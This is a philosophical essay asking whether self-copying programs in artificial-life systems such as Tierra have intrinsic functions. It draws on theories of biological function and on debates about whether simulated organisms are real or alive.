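# Whether digitally evolved organisms have functions of their own

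## What a function is, and what would make it intrinsic

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, occasionally with errors, and compete for space in a computer's memory and time on its processor. Researchers have kept populations of them since the early 1990s, most famously in the systems Tierra and Avida. A researcher writes the first program and sets the rules of the world it runs in. Copying errors then introduce variation, programs that copy themselves better crowd out the rest, and after enough generations the programs have traits that nobody wrote.

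Suppose that a program in a population of digital organisms has lost its own instructions for copying but still multiplies, because a short stretch of its code runs the copying routine of the program next door. Bedau, in *Artificial Life*, describes parasites of roughly this kind that evolved in Tierra. It is hard to know whether running the neighbour's routine is what that stretch of code is *for*, or only something it happens to do.

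A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up a pair of glasses, but only breathing is its function. The philosopher Justin Garson, who gives this example, sets three requirements for any theory of function in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016). The theory should distinguish functions from lucky accidents. It should also make sense of how biologists use functions to explain why a trait exists. When they say that a zebra's stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, they are partly explaining why zebras have stripes. Finally, the theory should allow a trait to have a function it cannot perform, as a broken arm does.

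All code does something, but saying that a stretch of evolved code has a function is a stronger claim. It means that the code has a job it could do badly or not at all.

### Functions from history

Larry Wright opened the modern debate in 1973 and boiled his idea down to two clauses, which Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, quote. The function of X is Z if

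1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood satisfies both clauses of the definition. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of there being hearts. The thumping sound satisfies only the second clause. Hearts produce it, but no animal has a heart because hearts thump, so the sound is a side effect.

The first clause looks odd because an effect seems to produce its own cause. The pumping that a heart does today cannot explain how it got into the chest. Cummins (1975) made this objection in *Functional Analysis*, arguing that what hearts do is causally irrelevant to their presence. He thought that a thing's function explains why the thing is there only when an agent put it there for a reason.

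Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effect account, which defines a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it in the past, and which therefore explains why the trait is there now. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and breed, and hearts exist today because of this. The account does not require backward causation, because a present heart is explained by the pumping of earlier hearts.

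Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, states the idea for anything produced by copying. Roughly, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of features the copying passed on, and if it exists because they did F. The definition does not require cells or genes. Millikan applies it to words and customs as well as hearts, and a program produced by repeated copying fits it quite literally.

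The appeal to history also explains how a trait can fail to perform its function. A trait's function depends on its past rather than its present condition, so a diseased heart that can't pump properly still has the function of pumping. It also follows that an object without the right past has no functions, however well it works. Millikan accepts this consequence. If molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the double's apparent heart would not have the function of pumping blood.

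Parasitic code likewise has no function when a copying error first produces it, even if it is immediately useful, because no earlier version of it has run a neighbour's routine. The code in its descendants can have a function, provided that it spread because it ran the neighbour's routine.

Garson thinks the restriction to copies is arbitrary. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, do not reproduce, but some of them compete. If a patch covers one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most cells in layer IV of its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. If the kitten is blind in both eyes from birth, the cells keep their normal mix. Disuse alone would not explain this difference, so the neuroscientists who did the experiments inferred that the synapses serving the open eye displace the others. Garson argues that a synapse that survives this competition has a function for the same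 reason the heart does, because it is there as a result of what it did. He therefore defines a trait's function as whatever the trait did, within a population, that led it to multiply more than its rivals or to outlast them.

This extension is hardly necessary for programs that copy themselves, but it would be very important for a neural network, which leaves no offspring and whose connections change strength during training.

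The words "within a population" are meant to exclude things like rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks that a rock which erodes has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the rocks are a heap, not a population, because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics replied with examples of rocks that collide as they roll down a mountain or turn in a tumbler. In a later paper, Garson tightened the definition of a population. Its members must be of the same type, and they must affect one another's prospects by using a common resource, so that each makes a difference to how far the others can use it. Colliding rocks share no such resource, but digital organisms do, since memory and processor time are limited and Tierra keeps removing old programs to make room for new ones.

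Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine for copying ball bearings that poses another problem for anyone who wants to attribute functions to programs. Through an accident of its construction, smooth bearings are more likely than rough ones to fall into certain gaps, and the machine duplicates whatever falls in, so smooth bearings come to predominate. Copying and selection both occur inside this machine that somebody built, yet the smoothness does not seem to be for anything. Garson replies that the bearings do not affect one another's chances of being copied. But they would if the machine had only a few gaps, because a bearing in a gap would keep another one out. The bearings would then compete for a shared resource, as the tightened definition requires. Either their smoothness would then have a function, or functions require more than selection in a population. A sceptic about digital organisms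 can say that Tierra does the same thing as the bearing machine, only with a more interesting product, and the selected-effect account alone does not provide a very good answer.

### Functions from the present, and from people

Cummins dropped the requirement that a function explain why the thing that has it exists. On the causal-role account, which descends from his paper, a part's function is what it contributes now to some capacity of the whole system. In his definition, the function of *x* in a system *s* is to do F, relative to an analysis of how *s* does G, if and only if *x* can do F in *s* and the analysis adequately explains how *s* does G partly by citing that ability. The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste, but as a producer of throbs relative to an explanation of the body's "circulatory noise". Cummins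 thought the second analysis barely worth giving, because it explains a sound by more sounds and appeals to almost no organisation in the system, but he conceded that the two analyses differ only in degree.

Evolved code passes this test. The parasitic stretch contributes to the program's capacity to multiply, so it has that causal-role function on its first day as well as after a million copies. But many other things pass too. Millikan points out that clouds function as producers of rain in the water cycle, though they have no purpose. The account as it stands also leaves no room for malfunction, because *x* must be able to do F to have F as its function. Biologists can narrow what counts as a function by fixing the capacity in advance. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, takes survival and reproduction as the relevant capacities, and notes that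 Christopher Boorse gets a notion of malfunction by adding a comparison with what is statistically normal for the species. That standard comes from outside the causal-role account.

The organisational account also ties function to a part's present contribution, but requires that a trait help to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the trait (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011, *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*). The heart, for example, pumps the blood that feeds the body, including the heart's own muscle. Mossio and colleagues argue that this loop explains why the trait exists and sets a norm for it to meet, so that malfunction makes sense without reference to ancestors. On this account, the heart of Millikan's accidental double would have a function, because it would help keep the double, and therefore itself, in existence. Whether any running program maintains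 itself in this way is disputed.

A thing has a designer's function because someone made it or uses it for a purpose. In Kingma's example, the wings of early aeroplanes had the function of facilitating flight even when they were incapable of it, because the designer's intention explains why they existed. So a designed thing can fail at its function from the start. Use can also give a thing a function. Cummins imagines a block of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and whose shadow the local people have used to tell the time for centuries. Its function is to tell the time, though nobody put it there for that.

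The functions of Tierra and Avida come entirely from their designers, who built them to study evolution. The parasitic code appeared inside such a system, and a researcher may have been glad to find it, but it is an open question whether the code has any function beyond serving the researcher's purposes.

### Intrinsic and original

A function is intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of what any observer thinks of the thing or wants from it, and observer-relative if the thing has it only in relation to someone's thoughts or wants. John Searle holds that all functions are observer-relative. In a passage that Kroes (2003) quotes in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, he writes that conscious observers and users assign functions from outside. If he is right, neither hearts nor digital organisms have intrinsic functions, so the question of whether digital organisms have them matters to those who disagree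 with him.

The other question is where the function comes from. A can opener has its function because people want to open cans, so its function is borrowed. A thing's function is original if it does not come from anyone else's purposes.

Whether a function is intrinsic and whether it is borrowed from somebody's purpose are separate questions. Nobody made clouds for anything, so their role in the water cycle isn't borrowed. But it isn't intrinsic either, because rain stands out among the many effects of clouds only when somebody asks how the soil stays moist. A dairy cow's high yield could have a function that is intrinsic and also, arguably, borrowed. Farmers chose which cows to breed based on their milk, and that would remain a fact about the past even if everybody gave up milk tomorrow and forgot about the breeding. As Garson points out, minds can be among the causes of a selection process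 without the resulting function consisting in anybody's present state of mind.

Bedau argues that the output of agents in artificial-life models has "an intrinsic meaning regardless of human interpretation", because the agents act in their own environment, with direct consequences for their well-being. By contrast, a person has to interpret the output of a typical neural network. The term "well-being" assumes rather a lot here, but the parasitic code does run its neighbour's routine, and spreads by doing so, whether or not anyone is watching. That is some reason to think that its function, if it has one, is intrinsic. The function may still not be original, because people set up the world in which running a neighbour's routine helps code to spread.

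Millikan's definition makes the charge of borrowing more exact. Besides functions that come from copying, which she calls direct, she recognises derived functions. A thing has a derived function when it is produced by a device that normally performs its own function by producing such things. A sceptic might argue that researchers built Avida to help them learn about evolution, that Avida does so by producing evolved code, and that the code therefore has the derived function of helping researchers learn.

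A digital organism's traits may have functions derived from its maker's ends, but the same item can have both a derived function and a direct one, and the two can even conflict. Garson reports an example of Millikan's in which the phrase "pass the salt" has the direct function of getting hearers to pass the salt, and takes on a contrary, derived function when somebody says it sarcastically. So to show that a digital organism's traits have no original functions, a sceptic must show that the selection which spread them was itself an expression of its maker's ends, not just that the organism serves those ends.

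### Functions without life

Tierra belongs to the field of artificial life. Christopher Langton, who coined that name, wrote in 1986 that he wanted to build models so close to living things that they would stop being models and become "examples of life themselves". Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, credits this statement with defining strong artificial life, the claim that some artificial systems, including some running programs, are alive. Weak artificial life is the view that the programs are models from which biologists can learn about life, and that nothing in the computer is alive.

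Rennard thinks the strong claim cannot yet be settled, because no definition of life accounts for the gradual passage from inert matter to living things, and nobody has established whether a computer can carry out the process of living or only imitate it. An argument by Steen Rasmussen illustrates the second difficulty. He argues that life in a computer is possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and there are criteria for telling the living from the non-living. But the premise about computers concerns simulation, and the argument gives no reason to think that simulating life produces life itself.

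We can ask whether digital organisms have functions without first settling whether they are alive. Words and can openers have functions but are not alive. Millikan's accidental double would breathe and digest as we do, and so seems to be alive, although on her account none of its parts has a function. An argument that digital organisms have functions therefore does not show that they are alive. Even if they were alive, as strong artificial life claims, that would not by itself give their traits selected-effect functions. The two issues are most closely related on the organisational account, where the standard example of a thing whose parts have functions is a living system that maintains itself.

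### Four questions for each case

Showing that selection favoured a trait for something it does requires evidence that earlier versions of the trait had that effect and spread because of it. It is not enough to show that the trait is useful. Nor is it enough to show that the trait is common, since a trait can spread by luck or because it happened to be in a successful program.

If selection did favour an effect, it also matters who decided what counted as success. An experimenter may specify a task and reward the programs that perform it, or may leave the programs to succeed or fail at copying themselves. A function looks much more like one borrowed from the experimenter if the experimenter chose the effect in advance.

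An intrinsic function also requires a real thing that has the trait. The physical contents of a computer's memory are electrical states. If a digital organism is only a convenient way of grouping some of those states, its functions depend on whoever does the grouping, so they are observer-relative whatever their history of selection.

Another question is whether the trait helps maintain the thing that has it. Selection can favour a trait that helps a thing leave copies without helping the thing itself persist. Smoothness in the bearing-copier, for example, gets a bearing into the gap but does not help maintain the bearing. This may be why smoothness seems to have no purpose even when the bearings have to compete.

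## Tierra: parasites that nobody wrote

The ecologist Thomas Ray thought biology suffered from having only one example of life to study. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes Tierra, the system he built to supply another. He started it with a single program, and within a few million steps parasites about half as long had appeared.

### The virtual computer

Tierra is a computer simulated in software, with its own machine language. Ray had two main reasons for not using a real one. Programs that evolved in it might get out and spread like viruses, and they might not evolve much, because almost any random change breaks an ordinary program. He therefore gave Tierra's language only 32 instructions, each five bits long. None of them contains a number, so flipping a bit always turns one valid instruction into another.

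A Tierran program jumps to a pattern of instructions rather than to a numbered address, as an ordinary program does. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when they run and serve only as marks, written here as 0 and 1. If a jump is followed by the marks 0001, the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues running the program from there. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which come together by matching shapes. The search usually extends no more than 200 to 400 instructions. If it finds no match, the system ignores the jump and records an error.

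The programs share a memory of about 60,000 instructions. Each program owns the block it occupies and can request one more block in which to build its offspring. No other program can write to these blocks, a protection Ray compares to a cell membrane. But any program can read and run the code in another program's block.

Every program has its own virtual processor, and the processors take short turns. The system flips a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions executed, and another once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. Errors move a program up the queue, so faulty programs tend to be removed first, though the risk also rises with age.

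Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, to help him debug the system. It is 80 instructions long, and 48 of these are marks. The pattern 1111 marks its beginning, 1110 marks its end, and 1100 marks the start of its copying routine. It reproduces as follows:

1. It searches backwards for 1111 and stores the address of its beginning.
2. It searches forwards for 1110 and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
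3. It asks for a new block of that length.
4. It calls the copying routine, which it finds by the pattern 1100, and the routine copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
5. It divides, which gives the copy its own processor, and goes back to step 3.

The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813.

### One changed bit

Ray traces a parasite to an error in a single bit. Suppose the third mark in the copying routine's pattern flips, changing 1100 to 1110, the pattern for the end of the program. A program born with this error searches for its end, stops about halfway, calculates its length as 45, and requests memory for 45 instructions. Its own copying routine no longer has the right pattern, so a neighbour's routine must already be doing the copying. The offspring gets the code for measuring itself, requesting memory and calling the copying routine, but not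 the routine itself.

This 45-instruction program cannot reproduce on its own. Near an ancestor, however, its call finds the pattern 1100 in the ancestor's block and starts the copying routine there. The routine copies whatever is at the addresses held by the processor that called it, which are the parasite's. When the copy is finished, control returns to the parasite's code, which divides. The host keeps running on its own processor and is harmed only by having another competitor.

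When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no host within reach. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do in the standard ecological models.

In some runs, programs of 79 instructions dominated for long periods, while parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two programs of one 79-instruction type, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could live alongside the same type, though fourteen other 51-instruction types he tested could not.

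Other hosts exploited the parasites. In one of these hyper-parasites, the copying routine jumps back into the hyper-parasite's own code instead of returning control to the program that called it. That code loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left populations of closely related programs. In these populations, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on a pattern at the end of its neighbour to get back to its own beginning. Cheaters as short as 27 instructions then appeared between them and captured the processor as it passed from one program to the next.

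### What the parasite's code is for

Nobody planned the parasite, but 44 of its 45 instructions are exactly as Ray wrote them. He even wrote the call, an instruction followed by four marks, but in the parasite it has a new effect, which is to run the neighbour's routine.

In the ancestor, the call has a designer's function, because Ray put it there to start the program's own copying routine. In his listing of the ancestor, he labels the instructions with their jobs and gives its parent as "human". After some generations the call also has a selected-effect function, because only programs with working calls left offspring.

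The first 45-instruction parasite inherited only that history, but its descendants also inherited a history of parasitism. Every parasite that reproduced did so because its call reached a routine in another program, so the call in later parasites has the selected-effect function of running a neighbour's code.

One could also say that the call has kept its old function of starting a copying routine, wherever that routine is. This description fits the history too, and the selected-effect account doesn't distinguish very sharply between the two. But it leaves out the call's reach into other blocks, which selection preserved because a call that could reach only the program's own code would have been useless to the parasites.

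The missing copying routine is a harder case. In runs where every program got turns of the same length, a program with 45 instructions to copy had an advantage over one with 80. Lacking the routine made the parasites short, which helped them spread, so selection favoured an effect of the absence. But an absence, like a tapeworm's lack of a gut, has no parts that could work badly. It seems better to attribute the function to the call, which lets the parasite do without the routine.

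The call malfunctions if an error changes one of its marks so that the mark no longer matches any copying routine, because the call then has a job it cannot do. If the marks are intact but no host is within reach, the call also fails, but nothing is wrong with it, as with a healthy lung under water. When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's routine, the parasite's own code does everything it did in its successful ancestors, and the trouble comes from the code it calls.

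The program that gave rise to the first parasite is an odder case. For generations, the end marker and the measuring code had given each program its correct length. In this program they gave 45 instead of 80, which is a malfunction if anything in Tierra is. The same marker and code gave 45 again in its offspring, but 45 was the offspring's correct length.

Parasites also had the beneficial effect of preserving diversity. Ray put hosts of twenty different sizes together, with mutation switched off, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, sixteen sizes remained, including the parasite. He compares this to the effect of a keystone species, whose presence allows many others to survive. On the selected-effect account, the diversity is a side effect, like the sound of the heart, because preserving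 it is not why parasites spread. Preserving diversity is a function only in the causal-role sense, for someone who wants to explain how so many sizes coexist.

### Selection or luck

All this assumes that the call spread because of what it did. Such claims are unusually easy to check in Tierra. The system saves each new type of program that reproduces successfully and records its parent, so researchers can trace its ancestry. They can also switch off mutation and test chosen programs against each other.

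Ray's trials partly explain why 79-instruction programs dominated. When a program of 79 instructions competed directly with one of 80, neither died out, so being one instruction shorter was not much of an advantage. Resistance to parasites is a better explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the 79-instruction program in that contest may not have been of the resistant type. Ray also does not identify the instructions that made programs resistant, so although selection may have favoured resistance, we can't attribute it to a particular trait.

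Bedau and Packard (1992) propose a more general test in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*. They built a model in which simulated bugs search for food, and counted how often the bugs used each of their genes. Each time a bug used a gene, it moved, which consumed food. If bugs kept using a gene over many generations, it presumably brought in more food than the movement consumed. The parasite's call is a good candidate for a function by this test, since calling takes processor time and successful parasites do it every time they reproduce.

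*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) adds a control for luck. The paper pairs each run of Echo, a model in which agents fight, trade and mate, with a "neutral shadow". The shadow has the same number of births and deaths and the same mutation rate, but chance alone determines which agents reproduce and die. If types of agent persist much longer in the real run than in the shadow, luck is a poor explanation for their persistence.

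The same control would work in Tierra, but it would not show which part of a program made it successful, because useless code gets copied along with useful code. To find that out, one has to alter one part and leave the rest unchanged. If parasites with a disabled call multiplied as fast as parasites with a working one next to the same hosts, the call would not explain their success.

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, made changes of this kind throughout programs and checked whether they altered how a program and its opponents behaved in pairwise contests. Changes could alter this behavior at 34 of the parasite's 45 positions and 62 of the ancestor's 80. These results are about causal-role functions, since they concern what the instructions contribute now. To show that the instructions also have selected-effect functions, a researcher would need to combine these results with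 the pedigrees.

### Who decides what counts as success?

Ray argues that Tierra's programs do not have to meet any standard of his. In a computer model of evolution, he says, whatever does the copying determines what counts as fit. Usually that is the simulator, which scores each candidate by a formula and copies the best. Tierran programs copy themselves, so there is no formula, and a program's success depends on its surroundings, including the other programs. Ray concludes that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". The phrase is figurative, but it reflects a real difference between set fitness, where the experimenter writes the criterion, and emergent fitness, where success depends only on how successfully programs copy themselves.

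However, the argument is hasty, because fitness depends on how long a program lasts and how much processor time it gets, and Ray wrote the rules for both. He acknowledges that giving programs equal turns on the processor favours short ones. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that in runs that favoured small size, one lineage shrank to 22 instructions and could copy itself in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839, making it 5.75 times as efficient. Ray suggests that such evolution could be used to optimise commercial software. When he made turns proportional to program length instead, programs of 400 to 800 instructions eventually took over. He therefore came close to specifying that the 22-instruction program be short, although he did so through a general rule about turns.

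No rule rewards running a neighbour's code, and whether it helps a program reproduce depends on the neighbours. The 45-instruction parasite persists alongside the ancestor but dies out between two resistant programs. Ray's rules are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the hosts, and the resistant hosts themselves evolved. In Schaffner's ball-bearing machine, by contrast, the gaps favour smoothness whatever the other bearings are like.

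Evolved programs can even exploit a rule in a way its author did not have in mind. After 15 billion instructions, one run contained a program of 36 instructions that requested a memory block of 72. Processor time in that run was proportional to block size, so the program got twice as much. It had also evolved to copy three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. Ray remarks that the code was so jumbled that a human would be very unlikely to write it that way.

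### Is the maker of the world the author of the parasite?

In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor gives Ray's design much more of the credit. He argues that parasites appeared in Tierra because fairly specific features of the system and the ancestor made them very easy to evolve. The details support him, since Ray allowed programs to run each other's code and let searches continue past the edge of a program's own block. He also chose two patterns, 1110 and 1100, that differ in only one place, so a single flipped bit was enough to produce a parasite. If he had chosen differently, parasites might have taken much longer to appear, or might not have appeared at all.

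So the parasite exists because of Ray's choices, but it doesn't follow that its function comes from them. When swallows nest on the beams of a barn, their nests are for raising chicks, whatever the farmer built the barn for.

A sceptic will reply that the farmer did not make the swallows, whereas Ray wrote the ancestor and nearly all of the parasite's code. But he wrote the call to start a program's *own* copying routine. If the parasite's call had simply inherited its function from him, it would be failing at that function every time a parasite reproduced. (Nor does a population need a written ancestor, since in other systems programs have begun to copy themselves out of random code.)

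The sceptic's better argument appeals to Ray's purpose for the whole system. He wanted evolution to produce diversity, and parasites are an example of it, so they may well have the derived function of serving his research. But parasites with working calls left more copies than parasites with broken ones because their calls reached a copying routine, not because Ray wanted diversity. The same thing would have happened even if he had found parasites a nuisance.

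A function seems to be borrowed from a designer to the extent that the designer chose the effect, or chose a rule in order to favour it. The broader principle that every function in a designed world is borrowed from its designer seems less plausible. It implies that the heart's function would be borrowed if somebody had designed the universe. Some religious believers might accept this, but it would make the originality of the heart's function depend on a question that no study of hearts could answer. By the narrower principle, the brevity of the 22-instruction program is at least partly Ray's. But Ray did not choose the parasite's use of its neighbour's code, or choose a rule in order to favour it, so the parasite has a good claim to an original function, provided that a running program is a real thing and not just a way of describing a computer's memory.

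### Evolution that runs out

Ray also claimed to have created life, which is harder to defend. He would count a system as living if it is "self-replicating, and capable of open-ended evolution". The parasite cannot replicate without a host, so it doesn't meet the first condition, though the population as a whole may.

Taylor's thesis, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, describes open-ended evolution as the continual appearance of new and successful forms from an indefinite variety, where evolution neither settles at an optimum nor cycles through a fixed set. Elsewhere, Taylor complains that Ray's definition doesn't specify what would make a system capable of this.

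Bedau and colleagues measured whether diversity and adaptive activity kept growing. Both did in the fossil record, but never in Echo. The study did not measure Tierra, though Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system would show such growth. Channon later reported one that did.

Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs directly, by asking how much of a program matters to what it does. Suppose that ω of the possible programs of length ℓ behave in the same way as a given program. Its complexity, counted in instructions, is then

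C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω

where ℓ is large enough for the result to settle. For example, if a program of 80 instructions would behave the same whatever stood in 20 of its positions, then ω is 32²⁰ and its complexity is 60.

In a run of six billion instructions that gave each program time in proportion to its length, programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity did not increase. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish then tried rules that gave long programs slightly less time. One program reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity early in its run, but there was no sign of continuing growth.

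These results count against calling Tierra alive by Ray's definition, although, as Standish notes, open-ended evolution and growing complexity are not obviously the same. They count much less against the claim about functions. The parasite's call has its function because of what it did for earlier parasites, whether or not Tierra would keep producing novelties forever, just as hearts would still be for pumping blood if animals stopped evolving.

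The measurements give us a reason not to assume that everything that evolved in Tierra has a function. One of the later programs in Standish's run was 397 instructions long, but changes could make a difference at only 28 of its positions, so most of its code probably had no function.

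## Whether a digital organism is a real thing or only a description of one

The parasite's call can have an intrinsic function only if the parasite is a real thing, and not just a convenient description of some of a computer's electrical states. Ray's statements can be used to support either view. He writes that he intends "to synthesize rather than simulate life". But when he explains why his programs could not escape and spread like viruses, he says that programs on a virtual computer are "nothing more than data on a real computer", and no more of a threat than a word processor's text file.

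A digital organism can be both data and a real thing, just as a text file takes up room on a disk and can be copied or deleted. Ray set aside a block of the real computer's main memory for Tierra's programs, so each copy of the parasite is the state of certain memory cells at a certain time. Calling it data implies that it can do nothing outside Tierra. Critics dispute whether it does anything inside Tierra or only represents something that would.

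Ray's claim that his programs copy themselves also needs qualifying, because they don't run directly on the real processor. The processor runs Ray's simulator, which reads and carries out each program's instructions. So a simulator does the copying in Tierra too, but it copies what the running program's instructions specify, not whatever scores best by a formula. DNA also needs enzymes to copy it. A critic can answer that DNA and enzymes are at least molecules, while a Tierran instruction is an instruction only because Ray wrote a simulator that responds to it.

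### A virtual fire is not hot

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad developed this criticism into a general argument against life in computers. In *Artificial Life: Synthetic Versus Virtual*, Harnad (1993) describes computation as manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. A good enough simulation of the solar system would predict the position of every planet far into the future, yet nothing in the computer would orbit anything. Real planets move whether or not anyone interprets them, but the symbols correspond to planets only because people interpret them that way, as they interpret the sentences in an astronomy book.

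Christopher Langton, whose hopes for artificial life defined the strong version of the claim, once asked Harnad to imagine a simulation that began with the conditions on the early Earth and evolved invertebrates, mammals, people and finally the two of them having that same conversation. Harnad accepts that this is possible in principle, and even that every property of real life would have a counterpart in the simulation. But he denies that anything in it would be alive, because having a counterpart of a property is not the same as having the property.

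*Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (Harnad, 1994) uses the example of a forest fire. A simulated fire can't spread to real trees, even if the computer drives devices that make a person feel heat and smell smoke. Nobody is tempted to think that the simulated trees are burning. Harnad suspects that people are tempted to think simulated organisms are alive because being alive, unlike burning, can't be observed directly, and because people half-consciously imagine that living things have minds.

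He argues against purely computational life, and only against systems that manipulate finite, discrete symbols, such as Tierra. He has no objection to artificial life made of unusual materials. If engineers built a species that could eat natural species, be eaten by them, and survive and reproduce among them, he thinks there would be no good reason to deny that it was alive.

### What functionalism about minds allows

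Defenders of digital life can appeal to functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that what makes something a mental state of a given type is its role in a system, not what it is made of. These roles are close to causal-role functions, and the theory does not require that selection favoured them. If a state in a silicon machine could be a pain because it played the right role, perhaps a pattern in such a machine could be alive for a similar reason.

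The philosopher Elliott Sober took up this analogy at an early conference on artificial life. *Learning from Functionalism* (Sober 1992) starts with a use of computers that he finds uncontroversial. Since the 1960s, population geneticists have used them to explore equations too hard to solve by hand. The models are about life, but the computer is only an aid to thought, like a slide rule. Engineers also use computers to calculate how a bridge responds to stress, and no one concludes that the computer is a bridge.

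The analogy with minds removes one objection to digital organisms, that they are made of the wrong material. Biologists already apply some of their concepts without regard to materials. A spider catching a fly and a pike catching a perch are both predation, though they have little in common physically. It isn't obvious, then, that reproduction requires carbon.

For a functionalist, a thing must actually play the relevant role, and a program that calculates how well a pump would work doesn't move any water. Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about consciousness in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*. He argues that functionalism alone doesn't imply, as people often say it does, that a digital computer could be conscious just by running the right program. That conclusion depends on further assumptions about computation. A functionalist about life would also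 need further assumptions to conclude that a program could be alive. Digestion breaks food down into materials that a body can use, and no program does that. Copying with occasional errors is a much better candidate for a role that a program can play.

### Simulation and realisation

Howard Pattee, a physicist who turned to theoretical biology, gave the distinction its best-known form in *Simulations, Realizations, and Theories of Life* (1989). A simulation stands for something else, whereas a realisation is a material thing that performs the function in question. They are judged by different standards, so making a simulation more accurate doesn't bring it any closer to being a realisation. A paper dart is a realisation of flight because it flies, but a flight simulator isn't, even if it reproduces every reading on an airliner's instruments.

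Pattee also thought that evolution requires a distinction between symbolic genotypes and material phenotypes, roughly the inherited description and the body built from it. Tierra has no such distinction. Ray compares its programs to the self-replicating RNA molecules that may have preceded cells, because a program's instructions both store its hereditary information and carry out its activity.

In a later paper, *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee complains that abstract models of life leave out physical laws and apply equally to living and lifeless systems, so they can't explain how the two differ. This is a reasonable criticism of Tierra as a theory of life, but it matters less for functions. A model that doesn't explain what is special about life may still contain items that spread because of what they did.

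### What kind of thing could it be?

Defenders of digital life rarely specify what they think is alive. In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, Olson (1997) asks whether digital organisms are made of matter, and if so, which matter; whether they are inside the computer; and what prevents one of them from biting him. He considers four answers and finds problems with all of them.

One answer is that a digital organism is a pattern of pure information. A program in this sense is what an author copyrights, as distinct from any particular copy. Olson objects that such a thing can't change. If someone corrupts a copy, the program itself stays the same and still runs properly elsewhere. Living things grow and die, so calling a program alive is like calling the elephant species a living thing in addition to all the elephants.

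He adds that elephants have patterns too, at least as complex as any program's. If patterns could be alive, there would be a purely informational elephant as well as the five-ton animal. There should then also be a physical organism in the computer, related to the program's pattern as the five-ton animal is to the elephant's. So the claim that a program's pattern is alive leads back to the claim that there is an organism in the hardware.

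A digital organism might instead be an electronic process, since processes change and everyone agrees that running a program produces them, but this view faces two objections. First, if a process in a computer could be an organism, an elephant's metabolism, which is an enormously complex process, would be one too, and there would be two living elephants where we had thought there was one. Second, a metabolism can't exist without an animal that has it, so by analogy a living process in a computer would need a living piece of computer.

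Olson thinks the most defensible answer is that the organism is a physical part of the computer. It would be a spidery thing made of metal and silicon, with a calculable mass. It could move only by taking over more hardware or giving some up, so it would be more like a plant than an animal. When its program stopped running, it would die, leaving "a wiry corpse". Chemical activity unites lifeless atoms into a bacterium, and Olson thinks that sufficiently complex electronic activity might do the same for some of the atoms in a computer. He calls the hypothesis bold but "not obviously absurd".

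Finally, the organism might inhabit another world, with its own laws of nature and no spatial relation to ours. Pattee asked why we should restrict life to non-symbolic environments when we don't restrict it to the Earth or to carbon, and Steen Rasmussen wrote of a reality that would be as real for an artificial organism as ours is for us. Olson compares these worlds with fiction. If writing a program creates a world, it is hard to see why writing *The Hobbit* didn't create one, with living hobbits in it. Programs are more detailed than novels, and can yield a definite result in situations their writers never considered, but adding detail to a description doesn't make it more likely that something fits it.

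Brian Keeley had already defended something like the hardware answer. Olson quotes his discussion of "blip world", an imaginary program modelled on Tierra. Keeley holds that blip world behaves biologically because of its physical properties, not its computational ones, and that the computer running it is "a very down-to-earth physical system". This is a good answer to Harnad, since hardware is more than a set of symbols that need interpreting. But it is a problem for Langton, who hoped to abstract life from any particular hardware. If biological behaviour depends on physical properties, then running the right program is not enough in itself, and we need to know which physical properties matter.

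The hardware answer also has a difficulty that Olson doesn't discuss. An operating system may move a program's data from one part of memory to another, or out to a disk and back. The organism would then vanish from one set of components and appear in another. Animals replace their matter too, but gradually. Anyone who thinks the organism survives the move seems to be tracking a pattern rather than a piece of hardware.

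Whether a digital organism is a material object matters less for functions than for life. Spoken words and heartbeats are events, and both can have functions. Olson objected that if processes were alive, there would be twice as many living elephants. Attributing functions to processes creates no similar problem, because the heart can be for pumping and each beat can be for pushing blood along. We can therefore attribute the function of a parasite's call to a copy of the call in memory, meaning certain memory cells in a certain state, without settling whether the whole parasite is a material object. We can't attribute it to the abstract pattern, because only instances of the pattern compete and leave copies.

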